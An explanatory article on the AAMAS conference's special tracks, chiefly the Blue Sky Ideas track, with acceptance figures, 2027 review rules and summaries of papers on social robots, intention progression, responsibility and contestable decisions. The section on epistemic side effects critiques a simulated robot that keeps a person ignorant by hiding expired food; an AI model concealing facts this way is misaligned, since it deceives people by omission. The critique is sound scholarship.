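# The AAMAS Blue Sky Ideas track and the conference's other special tracks

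## What are the AAMAS special tracks, and where does applied work go?

The International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS) is the main yearly research conference on software and robots that act with some independence. In this field, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses its actions, often on someone's behalf. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, sometimes with people among them, whose actions affect one another, such as robots sharing a warehouse or programs bidding in an auction.

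The conference began in 2002, when three meetings merged: the International Conference on Autonomous Agents, the International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems, and a workshop on agent theories, architectures and languages. In *Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* (2021), by Endriss, Nowé and colleagues, Maria Gini of the University of Minnesota said she thought the merger had kept the field from splitting into too many small conferences. A non-profit foundation, IFAAMAS, runs AAMAS and publishes its proceedings. The 25th edition, in Paphos, Cyprus, in May 2026, drew more than 950 participants from 45 countries, a record according to the organisers' report, *25th International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* (2026). The next is scheduled for 3–7 May 2027 in Hanoi.

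Most papers reach the conference through its main track, where reviewers mainly judge results. The Blue Sky Ideas track, one of several special tracks, is for short papers that propose a research direction and do not have to report results.

### Areas of interest and special tracks

An area of interest is a subject heading inside the main track. Authors choose one of eleven when they submit, such as Learning and Adaptation or Robotics and Control. The area for generative and agentic AI is new in 2026. Each area has its own chairs, but all have the same deadline. AAMAS's *Main Track* call for 2026 sets the same criteria for all eleven, including originality, soundness and reproducibility, and allows the organisers to move a paper to an area that suits it better.

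A special track takes submissions separately from the main track and has its own call, chairs and selection rules. Main track submissions for 2026 closed on 8 October 2025, while the special track deadlines fell between mid-November and early January. Some special tracks also have their own reviewers. AAMAS published separate reviewer lists for the AAAI and Blue Sky tracks.

The main track is far larger than the rest put together. In 2026 its committee reviewed 1,359 submissions and accepted 338 as full papers and 193 as extended abstracts, according to AAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026). For 2027 the organisers are adding the Findings of AAMAS, which *Information about Findings* describes as a publication category rather than a track. Authors submit to the main track as usual, and a sound paper that the committee does not select for the proceedings can appear in the Findings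 unless its authors opt out.

### The special tracks of 2026

AAMAS's *Third Call for Contributions to the Special Tracks* lists five special tracks for 2026, whereas the proceedings list four. The difference is only one of bookkeeping. The call counts competitions as a track of their own, and the proceedings put them together with demonstrations, under the same two chairs. The Doctoral Consortium stands beside the tracks in both lists. The chairs gave these counts for 2026:

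| Route | Who submits | Submissions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Sky Ideas | Researchers with a visionary or contentious proposal | 129 | 17 |
| JAAMAS | Authors of recent papers in the field's journal, by invitation | not given | 3 |
| AAAI | Authors of agents papers that the AAAI conference rejected | 37 | 19 |
| Demonstrations | Developers from universities and industry with a system to show | 67 | 44 |
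| Doctoral Consortium | PhD students | not given | 34 |

The JAAMAS track, named after the *Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, lets authors whose work went straight to the journal present it in person. The paper must be recent and must never have appeared in full at an archival conference. The track began in 2016, when it accepted all 16 submissions, according to AAMAS's *Introduction* (2016). The journal's own reviewers had already approved every one of them. The track has stayed small, with nine papers in 2025 and three in 2026. Under the terms of the call, the journal paper comes first, although the organisers' report on the Paphos conference wrongly describes the track as a way of getting into the journal.

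AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, covers all of AI, and it rejects some papers that AAMAS would want. The AAAI track gives these papers a faster second review. A paper qualifies if it is relevant to agents research and no AAAI reviewer scored it below a "weak reject". Its authors send AAMAS one file with the original submission, all the AAAI reviews and scores, a revised version with the changes marked in colour, and up to two pages of reply to the reviewers. They must also name one of the main track's areas of interest, so a paper can belong to both an area and a special track. The track accepted about half of its submissions in 2026, twice the main track's rate for full papers. The entry condition probably explains much of that gap, because it excludes the weakest papers before AAMAS reviews them.

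For demonstrations, the system matters more than the paper. Developers submit two pages describing it, a page of references, a page on the equipment they need, and a video of at most five minutes. AAMAS's *Demonstrations* call drops the main track's double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, and encourages authors to identify themselves. The committee considers novelty, likely impact, and whether the demonstration will engage an audience. A team member must attend to run it live. AAMAS also invites proposals to organise competitions on topics of interest to the field, but the chairs give no separate count of these.

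The Doctoral Consortium gives PhD students research feedback and career advice from senior people in their specialism. It is older than AAMAS. Gini traces it to the Autonomous Agents conference in Barcelona in 2000, where the organisers matched each student author with an established researcher.

### Innovative Applications, formerly a track

Applied work now goes to the main track, in an area called Innovative Applications, though older calls had a separate special track for it. A paper on an agent system for hospitals goes through the same process as one that proves a theorem about voting. According to the area's description, submissions should show measurable benefits, and collaboration with the people an application affects is highly valued.

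It is also the smallest area. AAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2025) reports 40 submissions, of which the committee accepted 20% as full papers. In 2026 it accepted 27% of 52 submissions. The rate for the whole main track rose only from 24.5% to 25.5%, so applied papers went from below the average to slightly above it. However, the change comes to about six papers, too few to call a trend. For 2027 the area has a longer name, Innovative Applications and Societal Impact, according to ISPR's *Call*, a research society's repost of the invitation to submit.

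In 2011 AAMAS had separate tracks for robotics, virtual agents (animated characters that imitate human behaviour) and innovative applications. The applications track continued an earlier Industry Track, and the other two dated from 2008. Ana Paiva, another contributor to the retrospective by Endriss and colleagues, writes that by then the field had matured and embodied agents clearly deserved an important part in it. All three tracks were still running in 2016, when Innovative Applications reviewed 38 papers and accepted 10 as full papers, a rate of 26%, which is close to the area's rate today.

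AAMAS's *Call for Papers* for 2018 still has three such tracks, two of them under new names. The virtual agents track had become Socially Interactive Agents, as the co-chair Cafaro (2017) told a mailing list in *Submit to the Social Agents Track at AAMAS 2018*. The applied track had become Industrial Applications, and its reviewing differed from ordinary academic reviewing much more than the present area's does. Practitioners could submit a video, slides or the software itself, with a one-page summary; a scientific paper was optional. Reviewers looked for use on real problems over a reasonable period, evidence of impact, and lessons about what had and had not worked. At a "speed dating" event, companies looking for AI talent pitched themselves in one minute and two slides before meeting researchers.

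By 2024, the main track at AAMAS had areas for Innovative Applications and for human-agent interaction, which now covers socially interactive agents. It also had a robotics area by 2025. The exact dates of the changes are unclear from the archived calls, but the applied track disappeared sometime between the 2018 and 2024 conferences, and the robotics track between 2018 and 2025.

The change affects which applied work gets in. Reviewers in the main track judge the technical contribution, and a team with a useful deployment but little new science would find that standard harder to meet than the 2018 criteria. Such a team might now do better with a demonstration or at Industry Day, where SAP and two other companies presented practical applications in 2026.

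Michael Luck of King's College London observes in the retrospective that people keep asking where the deployed applications of agents research are. He says they exist, but that companies have often kept quiet about the technology to protect a commercial advantage, as with trading systems. Gini is less positive and finds that the long effort to design agent architectures has not produced many systems in real use. Both may be right, since Luck is counting techniques used inside other products, while Gini is counting whole systems built as agents.

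### An applied paper: siting health facilities in Ethiopia

Ethiopia's Ministry of Health is upgrading some of its basic health posts to offer services such as childbirth and postnatal care, but it cannot afford to upgrade them all. In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) worked with the Ministry and the Ethiopian Public Health Institute on a method for choosing which posts to upgrade. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAMAS2026 best paper award winners* (2026) lists the paper among the nominees for the main prize. The published version has no area label, and it would fit either Search, Optimization, Planning and Scheduling or Innovative Applications, so it is unclear whether the figures above include it.

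Half of the problem is easy to quantify. Each grid cell in a region has a known population and counts as covered if its people can walk to an upgraded post within two hours. The aim is to cover as many people as possible with a fixed number of upgrades. A greedy algorithm does this well. It repeatedly picks the site that adds the most newly covered people, until no upgrades are left. Because extra sites bring diminishing returns (the coverage function is "submodular"), the greedy algorithm always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

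The other half is hard to put into numbers. Experts give their advice in sentences, such as that every zone should have at least three facilities, and they may contradict one another. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore use a language model to set the number of upgrades for each district and a planning algorithm to place them within it.

The procedure starts from the plain greedy solution. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the current number of facilities per district, the populations, the budget and the advice, and it may move one or two facilities between districts. A modified greedy algorithm then turns the new district totals into exact sites. After each attempt, the program reports how coverage and allocation have changed, and the model turns this into written instructions for the next one.

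Two settings, α and β, each between 0 and 1, limit how much coverage the plan can give up to follow the advice. For roughly the first fraction α of its picks, the algorithm compares the best site anywhere with the best site in a district that is still below the model's allocation. It picks the second only if that site adds at least β times as many people as the first. In one worked example, β is 0.5, the best site anywhere adds 10, and the best site within the allocation adds 4. Because 4 is less than half of 10, the algorithm picks the first site. For the remaining picks, it follows the model's allocation.

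Trabelsi and colleagues prove that the finished plan reaches at least 1 − e^(−αβ) of the best possible coverage. With α and β both at 1, this bound is the familiar 63%. With β still at 1, it falls to 39% when α is 0.5 and to zero when α is 0. The same bound holds when the money arrives in yearly instalments, as it normally would for a ministry. Each region's planners are meant to choose their own settings, depending on how much weight they want to give to local judgement.

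The tests used 2026 population projections for three regions (Afar, Somali and Benishangul-Gumuz). In all three, giving the model feedback in words produced plans that followed the advice notably better than feedback in numbers did, but covered slightly fewer people. As expected, raising α generally increased coverage and reduced agreement with the advice. Trabelsi and colleagues plot these results without quoting percentages, so readers have to estimate from the charts how many more people are left without a nearby facility when plans follow the advice.

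Trabelsi and colleagues also report that both kinds of feedback respected the coverage guarantee, but they ran that comparison with α at 0, where the guarantee is zero and any plan would meet it. A more serious limit is that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the advice, with no Ethiopian expert involved in writing it. The model generated 20 sentences from four imaginary experts, with deliberate contradictions, and also wrote the function that scored how well each plan followed them. The maps and populations are real, but the agreement with "experts" is agreement between one Gemini model and another. Advice from Ministry staff could well be vaguer and harder to score, and Trabelsi and colleagues do not yet report any upgrade that the Ministry has chosen using the method.

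## How are Blue Sky papers chosen, and what became of early winners?

The Blue Sky Ideas track began in 2013 as Challenges and Visions. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US body that encourages computing researchers to debate longer-term and more ambitious goals, sponsored the track and funded prizes for the three best papers. Jeff Rosenschein of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem chaired the committee and wrote the account of its work in Hines (2013), *CCC Sponsors Challenges and Visions Track at AAMAS 2013*.

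### The 2013 vote

The committee reviewed 24 papers without seeing the authors' names, then used ratings and discussion to narrow them to six. Only members who did not know who had written any of the six could take part in the final vote. This excluded Rosenschein, as chair, and a member who had written one of the papers. The remaining six of the eight members each ranked all six papers.

The committee counted the rankings by single transferable vote. Each ballot counts first for the voter's top choice. A paper that reaches a fixed quota takes one of the three places, and its surplus votes pass to the next choices on those ballots. If no paper reaches the quota, the one with the fewest votes drops out and its ballots pass to their next choices. Rosenschein does not give the quota, but the usual formula makes it two when six people fill three places. Two voters who ranked a paper first could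 then secure it a prize even if the other four ranked it last, which suits a track for risky ideas.

As a check, the committee also ran a Borda count. With six papers, this normally gives five points for each first place, four for each second and so on down to none for last. It favours papers that most voters like fairly well over papers that a few voters love. Both methods produced the same three winners in the same order. Gal Kaminka of Bar-Ilan University came first with a challenge about robots' social skills. A Harvard team came second with a proposal on support for collaborative health care plans, and a team from Japan came third with a proposal on the resilience of systems.

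### The name and the sponsor

The CCC was using the name Blue Sky Ideas by February 2014, when Hines (2014), in *Blue Sky Ideas Track Being Held at AAMAS 2014*, reported 26 submissions and three more winners. But AAMAS kept the old name in its 2014 proceedings and adopted the new one in its call for 2015, with "Visions and Challenges in AAMAS" in brackets after it. The list of organisers for AAMAS (2016) still combines the two names.

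A conference that wants support from the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) sends a short description of itself and a proposed committee for the track, according to the CCC's *Blue Sky Conference Track at AAMAS 2020* (2020). The CCC then helps pay for the winners' travel. Under AAMAS's *Blue Sky Ideas Track* call for 2021, the best paper earned a $1,000 grant, and two papers with special mentions, including one on responsibility research, earned $500 each.

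The latest clear evidence of CCC support is an acknowledgement in IFAAMAS's *Awards* (2025). It is unclear whether the support continues. The calls for 2026 and 2027 don't mention the CCC, but neither do those for 2019, 2022 and 2023, so the omission is only weak evidence that the funding has stopped.

### What reviewers look for

A Blue Sky paper has four pages, plus as many as it needs for references. Review is double-blind, as in the main track, and authors present accepted papers in talks. The criteria have grown a good deal since 2019, as the AAMAS calls for 2019, 2022 (*Call for Blue Sky Ideas*) and 2026 (*Blue Sky Ideas*) show.

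| Criterion | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | none | Relevance to agents research | Also whether the ideas push applications forward |
| Novelty | Novelty of the ideas | Visionary compared with the state of the art | Visionary, as opposed to the obvious next step |
| Grounding | none | Solid understanding of the state of the art | Also older theory, and ideas from about the last three years |
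| Impact | none | Impact on agents research | Also impact on the people meant to benefit |
| Rigour | Rigour and critical reflection | Clarity, rigour and critical reflection | Clarity, rigour and critical reflection |

AAMAS's *Blue Sky 2018* call had already used the short list a year earlier, and the five headings were in place for the 2021 conference. Most of the extra detail in the 2026 column dates from AAMAS's *Call for Blue Sky Ideas* for 2023. That call defined "relatively new" research as work from the last five years, which had been shortened to three by 2026.

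In 2018 and 2019 the organisers warned authors that the track was the wrong place for preliminary work or reports on existing approaches, but later calls omit this warning. The organisers also used to invite "controversial debate", but in the 2026 call they invited only "debate". The 2026 chairs kept the older phrase in their welcome message, so the change may not mean much.

The track's stated criteria have become more demanding. In 2026 reviewers have to consider who would benefit from an idea and whether the authors have kept up with recent work, whereas in 2019 they could pass an original and carefully argued idea without asking who would benefit. A paper that revives a neglected idea from the 1990s gets some credit for knowledge of older theory, but will have difficulty with the criterion on recent work. The organisers publish no weights for the criteria, so a very original paper could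 still be accepted with a poor score on one of them.

### Submissions and acceptances

The track was tiny for some years, accepting one paper in 2016 and, according to AAMAS's *Chairs' Welcome* (2017), one in 2017. The table compares the Blue Sky acceptance rate with the share of reviewed main-track submissions that became full papers.

| Conference | Blue Sky submissions | Accepted | Blue Sky rate | Main-track rate |
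|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAMAS 2016 | 13 | 1 | 8% | 27% |
| AAMAS 2017 | 15 | 1 | 7% | 28% |
| AAMAS 2023 | 45 | 8 | 18% | 24% |
| AAMAS 2024 | 35 | 10 | 29% | 27% |
| AAMAS 2025 | 51 | 12 | 24% | 24% |
| AAMAS 2026 | 129 | 17 | 13% | 25% |

Some of the main-track acceptance rates here differ from those the chairs print. For 2026, for example, the chairs print 25.5%, but their counts give 24.9%. The 20% in IFAAMAS's *Proceedings of the 23rd International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* (2024) appears to include submissions that never reached a reviewer.

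In 2024 and 2025, Blue Sky submissions were about as likely to be accepted as main-track submissions were to be accepted as full papers. In 2026 they were roughly half as likely. Blue Sky received two and a half times as many submissions as in 2025, but the number of accepted papers rose only from 12 to 17. Main-track submissions grew by a third. The main track also accepts extended abstracts, which bring its overall acceptance rate to around 40%. The chairs report no such category for Blue Sky papers.

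The track's acceptance rate was lower in 2016 and 2017 than the 13% of 2026. The committee accepted only one paper from very few submissions, so a flood of submissions cannot explain the low rate. With a single acceptance, the track worked more like a prize competition than a conference session.

### The 2027 rules

For 2027 the organisers have changed the procedure itself. AAMAS's *Call for Blue Sky Ideas* for that year sets out these steps:

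1. Authors submit the paper with two compulsory statements. One is a rationale, which explains why the work belongs in this track and not in the main one. Reviewers and chairs both see it. The other describes the authors' background, past contributions and expertise, and only the chairs see it.
2. Every paper receives a light review. The committee rejects those that have no realistic chance or do not suit the track at all. The deadline for papers was 12 November 2026 and the early decisions were due on 30 November.
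3. The remaining papers receive full reviews, and their authors can reply between 4 and 7 January 2027.
4. The chairs look briefly at the authors' track records before making decisions, which are due on 21 January.

The organisers don't say why they split the review in two, though a quick first round would save reviewers' time after a year in which submissions more than doubled. They say the statement on track record is meant to ensure that vision papers are "grounded in expertise", and the call lists it alongside the five older criteria.

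There is a reasonable case for a light check by the chairs, which could catch proposals that sound plausible only because their authors do not know the difficulties. A main-track reviewer can check a proof or look for a flaw in an experiment, but a vision paper may have neither. Four pages of confident speculation are easy to write, and someone who has worked on a problem for years is more likely to know why the obvious solutions failed.

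However, reviewers already judge from the paper whether a proposal is well grounded. A well-grounded proposal by an unknown author passes that test, so the new criterion can only count against it, or count in favour of a weaker proposal by somebody well known. Students and researchers from other disciplines are most at risk. 63% of submissions to the 2017 conference had a student as main author, and the Blue Sky call asks for ideas that cross disciplines. A biologist with a good idea about robot swarms may have no record in agents research.

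The rule also reverses a choice made in 2013, when people who knew who had written the papers could not vote on the winners. In 2027 the chairs, who make the decisions, will know who wrote each paper, but the reviewers still will not. Because the field is small and past winners often come back to run the track, chairs will sometimes judge the records of people they know. Frank Dignum, who shared third place in 2014, chaired the track in 2016, Kaminka co-chaired it in 2023, and Nirav Ajmeri, one of the winners in 2020, is co-chair for 2027.

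The organisers promise to evaluate records only "lightly", but they set no minimum and do not explain whether the chairs can reject a paper that reviewers liked because of a thin record. If the chairs use the statement only to break ties or to query an odd submission, newcomers may lose little. The share of first-time authors among the accepted papers would be a fair test of the effect on newcomers, but AAMAS has not published that figure for earlier years.

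### Kaminka's challenge on social robots

*Curing Robot Autism* (Kaminka, 2013), which won the first round, starts from the complaint that robots do not know how to behave around people or other robots. Autism is a loose metaphor for this. Researchers usually build a robot that works alone and then add rules for the social situations its task will involve, such as when to give way to someone in a corridor. These rules are of little use in the next project, so another team has to start again.

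Kaminka wanted robots to have, from the start, general components of social intelligence that they could use in any task. Kaminka challenges agents researchers to identify these components and build them into real systems, and argues that their field is unusually well placed to do this because it borders on computer science, robotics, neuroscience and the social sciences, and because its researchers had already done similar things on a smaller scale.

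The response to Kaminka's challenge was modest. Kaminka published a second paper, *Curing Robot Autism: A Challenge to the Community*, in 2014. That year's third prize went to *From Autistic to Social Agents*, by Dignum and two colleagues, whose title uses the same metaphor, though that doesn't prove influence. Bar-Ilan University's record of Kaminka's original paper shows 41 citations, but it is unclear whether they belong to that paper or the follow-up. It is hard to point to a robot, a software library or a research project that exists because of the challenge.

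This may be partly because Kaminka's abstract offers open questions but no test, deadline or shared task. A researcher who built one of these components would have had no agreed way to show that it met the challenge. Work on robots' social behaviour could have moved in Kaminka's direction without anyone crediting the paper.

### The goal-plan tree contest

*Progressing Intention Progression* (Logan, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2017), the 2017 winner, was much more specific, calling for a competition with a date and a list of jobs to do. The CCC again sponsored the track, and Wright (2017), in *Blue Sky Ideas Conference Track held at AAMAS 2017*, announced the paper, the only one the committee had accepted, as the winner.

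The problem concerns belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a common type that works from a library of plans written in advance by a programmer. Such an agent often has several goals at once, so it must keep deciding which plan to use for each goal and which of the plans already under way to advance next. Logan and colleagues call this the intention progression problem. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*, a later paper by Yao, Alechina and Logan (2024), gives a simple example. A Mars rover has goals at two places, A and B, and enough battery to reach either one but not to travel between them. It can achieve both only if it first pursues a third goal, recharging.

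A goal-plan tree sets out the agent's options. The top node is a goal, and the nodes below it are the plans that could achieve it. The agent needs only one of these plans, but it must carry out all the steps listed below the plan it chooses. Each step is either an action or a subgoal with plans of its own. In the paper's example, the agent can achieve goal G0 with plan P0, which has an action and one subgoal, or plan P2, which has two actions and two subgoals.

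An agent with n top-level goals has a set of trees T = {t₁, …, tₙ} and a set of markers S = {s₁, …, sₙ} that show how far it has got in each. At every cycle it may advance one marker, but only if the next step is an action whose preconditions hold or a subgoal for which at least one plan would currently work. A solution is a policy Π(T, S) that picks the marker to advance, and the best policy maximises a utility function U. The contest's organisers define U. They might count the goals achieved, for example, or give extra weight to urgent ones.

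This differs from classical hierarchical planning, in which a planner works out a complete, conflict-free sequence of steps in advance. That is slow, and the plan may be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. BDI agents concentrate on the next step, but in 2017 most of their programming languages used crude methods to choose it, such as giving each plan a turn. Better methods existed but were difficult to compare, because their developers had no common data format or test problems.

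Logan and colleagues proposed to hold the contest alongside AAMAS 2018. The organisers would agree on a file format, define the problems, collect examples, invite entries and score them automatically, and then publish all the code. One tool, GenGPT, could already generate random trees of any size. The contest would also need realistic examples, which the team hoped to extract from published agent programs and existing planning competitions.

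The contest missed that date. In August 2019, *Intention Progression Competition 2020* (Logan, 2019) invited people to register for what was still the first competition, now under a new name. Entrants would write a solver for a simple agent in a simulated world, and the solvers would compete on benchmark problems in April 2020. The organisers would announce the results at AAMAS in May. The conference moved online that year because of the pandemic, and its workshop on engineering multi-agent systems included a paper about the contest, *The Intention Progression Competition* (Castle-Green, Dewfall and Logan, 2020). No ranking or winner seems to be on public record, so it is unclear whether the competition took place.

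The test problems have lasted longer. *The Intention Progression Problem*, a project description from January 2026, refers to a list of challenging problems that the competition maintains. It proposes to translate them into Gwendolen, a BDI programming language that by default takes intentions in the order they arrived. The project would measure how well this default does on the problems and then try to beat it. This use is close to one purpose Logan and colleagues gave for holding a contest, which was to supply common problems and formats.

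The name of the problem has also lasted. The 2024 paper with the Mars rover credits the term "intention progression" to the 2017 paper, though Logan is an author of both. Research on the problem continued too. *Intention Progression under Uncertainty* (Yao, Alechina and colleagues, 2020) presents a scheduler for agents that are unsure what state the world is in. The scheduler tries out randomly sampled sequences of steps before choosing one, and in experiments it achieved the agent's goals even under significant uncertainty. Logan and Thangarajah co-wrote the paper, but Yao and Logan had published on the same kind of method in 2016, before the call, and would probably have continued without the call.

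## What have Blue Sky papers proposed for responsible agents and their effects on people?

Kaminka's challenge and the contest for BDI agents were about making agents more capable, while four later Blue Sky papers are about how capable agents affect people. Their topics are dividing responsibility for a shared harm, robots that leave people with false beliefs, challenges to automated decisions, and rules that no longer fit the values of the people who live under them.

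### Dividing responsibility for a shared harm

*Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) calls for software that can distinguish the ways a party may be responsible for an outcome and work out how much responsibility each party bears. In a crash involving three driverless cars, two pedestrians and a human driver, for example, one party may have caused the crash, another may have been able to prevent it, and a third may have known it was coming. The paper received a special mention in 2021, according to AAMAS's *Blue Sky Ideas Award* page.

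They first distinguish responsibility by time. Prospective responsibility, for an outcome that has not happened yet, falls on whoever can or should bring it about, while retrospective responsibility, for an outcome that has happened, falls on whoever caused it or could have avoided it.

*Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the argument, distinguishes more clearly between responsibility, blame, accountability and liability. An agent that causes a harm is blameworthy only if it acted knowingly. A child who kills a parent while playing with a pistol is responsible for the death but may not be blameworthy, because the child may not know what a pistol can do. Accountability concerns tasks, so if Alice is in charge of transport for a picnic and none arrives, she is accountable. Courts could then use findings about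 blame and accountability as a basis for legal liability.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a group causes the harm. Suppose one traveller poisons a companion's water canteen, another traveller empties it, and the companion dies of thirst. Asking whether the death would have happened without each person's act clears both of them, because the canteen would still have been empty without the poison, and the companion would have drunk poison if it had not been emptied. The two are plainly responsible together, but it is unclear how much responsibility each bears, a gap known as a responsibility void.

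Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility with methods for splitting a joint cost, which give each agent a share according to its contribution. The shares are fair in several useful senses, but calculating them takes too much computation for large groups, because such methods usually compare what every possible subgroup could have done, and 20 agents already form more than a million subgroups. Shares may also change from minute to minute. When a surgeon operates with a semi-autonomous robot, for example, a fair division depends on which of them controlled each instrument at the time.

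The same degrees of responsibility could help designers before anything goes wrong. If only one of three programs can update a stored value, the other two can't correct it when that program fails. Giving a second program part of the responsibility makes the system somewhat less efficient but more resilient.

The research agenda has three themes. Agents should weigh their responsibility for an outcome alongside time and cost. They need ways to handle conflicting norms, as when a car carrying a patient must break the speed limit or risk arriving late. They also need to do both with incomplete knowledge, partly by learning a group's norms from data.

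Some philosophers object that humans must stay in control of the relevant decisions and so remain morally responsible for them. Yazdanpanah and colleagues reply that people can take over from a machine only if they understand what they are taking over and when, and that designers have to make this possible. This reply deals with control better than it deals with blame. They also hold that any agent with some autonomy should bear some of the blame. If the shares add up to a whole, any blame assigned to the machine reduces the share borne by a person or a company. They accept that prison means nothing to a machine and treat sanctions as a way to steer its later behaviour, which may make the next journey safer but does not compensate an injured pedestrian.

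California's AB 316 takes the opposite approach, which Srinivasan (2026) describes as the principle that people cannot disclaim responsibility by pointing to an AI system's autonomy. Srinivasan wants legislators to settle who is liable when agents from several developers cause harm together. Each developer could be liable for the whole harm or for a share proportional to its fault, or the law could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. None of these options makes the agents themselves liable.

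### A test with agents that care about others

Yazdanpanah and Sebastian Stein, who co-wrote the 2021 Blue Sky paper, returned to the subject at AAMAS 2026 in *The Triad of Identity, Trust and Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026). The new paper is only loosely linked to the Blue Sky paper. It instead cites a companion article, *Different forms of responsibility in multiagent systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021), and defines responsibility much more narrowly, as the extent to which an agent takes the welfare of others into account, which leads it to cooperate.

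The test was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma among 25 simulated agents. Two agents that cooperate get 6 points each, and two that defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. A selfish agent therefore does best in any single game by defecting.

Deshmukh and colleagues gave each agent an "elasticity" γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much it cares about its neighbours in a network. It also has a distance d to each neighbour, which shrinks or grows with experience. If π stands for points, agent a tries to maximise

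u(a) = [π(a) + Σ γ^d · π(b)] / [1 + Σ γ^d],

where the sums run over its neighbours b. Trust also passes along chains of acquaintances, so an agent can estimate a distance to a stranger whom its neighbours know. An agent with no connection at all gets no weight. The agents played 100 rounds against everyone else, adjusted their distances, and played another 100, and the researchers repeated the simulation with ten random seeds.

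| Elasticity | Games in which both cooperated | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.05–0.35) | 22% | 18,031 |
| Medium (0.35–0.65) | 64% | 26,125 |
| High (0.65–0.95) | 83% | 27,803 |

Much of this follows from the design, since agents that value each other's points would be expected to cooperate more. If an agent weights a single opponent's points by w, then against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 6 + 6w and defecting is worth 10, so cooperating is better when w is above two-thirds. The medium setting is more informative, because its agents earned 94% as much as the most caring ones.

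The main gap is that the caring agents never faced a population of determined cheats, because in the comparison with other strategies, all agents in a run used the same one. Deshmukh and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the model would suit cybersecurity because attackers could not game it. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) raise a broader problem for trust based on past behaviour. They argue that agents built on language models lack the grounding that reputation systems need. A good record is useful only if the agent that earned it is still the one acting, and an operator can replace the model behind an agent overnight.

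### False beliefs as a side effect

If someone secretly eats the cake in the fridge, a housemate may still look forward to having it after dinner, because they still believe, now falsely, that it is there.

AI safety researchers had already studied side effects, which are unwanted changes that an agent makes because its objective does not rule them out. The usual example is a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room. The Blue Sky paper *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the idea to changes in what people or other agents know or believe.

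An agent can create a false belief by giving wrong information, by doing something that onlookers misread, or by changing the world without being seen. It can also leave people ignorant, for instance by moving their things. Even a true belief can do harm. Suppose that during a pandemic, Bob wrongly thinks the shopping mall is closed. If his virtual assistant corrects him, he may go there and catch the disease.

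Klassen and colleagues propose a change to the robot's reward. In their setting the robot finishes its task first, and only then does a person start theirs. The robot earns its usual reward at each step and a bonus at the end:

α₂ · E[V(h, s)]

Here s is the state in which the robot leaves the room, h is what the person has observed, and V is the total reward the person can then expect. The term h is needed because someone who saw the robot move the plates will look in a different cupboard from someone who did not. E is an average over the tasks the person might have in mind, and α₂ sets how much the person's result counts. (The full formula has a discount factor too, which was 1 in the tests.)

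They tried this in a small simulated kitchen where the robot cooks a meal and the person comes in afterwards. The table gives the points the person lost because of what each kind of robot did.

| What the person faces | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot considers what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
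| Needs the dishes, checks one cupboard only | cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| Wet floor with a warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Expired food in a cupboard | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The third robot put everything back where it had found it and lost 4 points by doing so. In the wet-floor test, it gave up 2 points to walk around the sign, because knocking the sign over would have lost the person 10. With α₂ at 4.01, that loss counted as about 40 points to the robot.

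In tests, the reward worked when the robot had the right information, but the researchers supplied that information by specifying the person's possible behaviour by hand. A household robot would have to infer it. The method also has no explicit model of beliefs, and it penalises a false belief only if the belief leaves the person worse off.

A more serious objection is that the robot protects the person from the expired food by closing the cupboard, which keeps them ignorant of what is in the kitchen. A considerate housemate would tell them the food had gone off. The robot's reward depends only on how well the person does, so it doesn't favor honesty over concealment when both lead to the same result.

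Klassen and colleagues do not reply directly, but they list deciding which epistemic side effects to avoid as a research challenge. They note that parents can acceptably tell children about the tooth fairy, and that a real household has several people with conflicting aims. Their other two challenges are to build beliefs into the method and to model those beliefs realistically, since people forget things and miss obvious conclusions.

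### Challenging a decision

If a bank's software rejects a loan application and the bank explains that the software took the applicant's age into account, the applicant knows something about how the decision was made, but not whether it was acceptable. In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) argue that the bank should also give a justification, showing that the decision meets outside standards. Age alone would not be a valid reason under anti-discrimination law, but the bank might show that its policy requires applicants to be of legal age and to finish repaying before they retire.

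European data protection law gives people a right to contest fully automated decisions but does not set out a procedure for doing so. In *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020), Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues complained that AI researchers paid this right much less attention than the right to an explanation. Three of its four authors also worked on the 2025 paper.

To challenge a decision, an affected person would need a representative of the system who must respond, and a standard that both sides accept. The person could then dispute the input data, the algorithm's fairness or accuracy, or the decision itself. Nobody has to see inside the algorithm, so the procedure would work for any system whose inputs and outputs are visible. Outside auditors could separately demand changes to the algorithm as a whole.

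The appeal is a formal dialogue in which the two sides take turns to give arguments of three kinds:

- **Supposition:** a bare claim, such as that the bank should reject the loan. This is the weakest kind, and the other side can demand a reason simply by asserting the opposite.
- **Association:** a claim with a reason, such as that the applicant cannot have a youth loan because they are over 18.
- **Perception:** a claim that rests on the system's input, such as the age on an identity card. This is generally the strongest kind.

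In the youth loan case, the applicant might answer that there is an exception for unemployed people under 25. The representative might then point out that the identity card gives an age of 26. The side that runs out of strong enough arguments loses, so the appeal fails unless the applicant can show that the card is wrong or that the system misread it.

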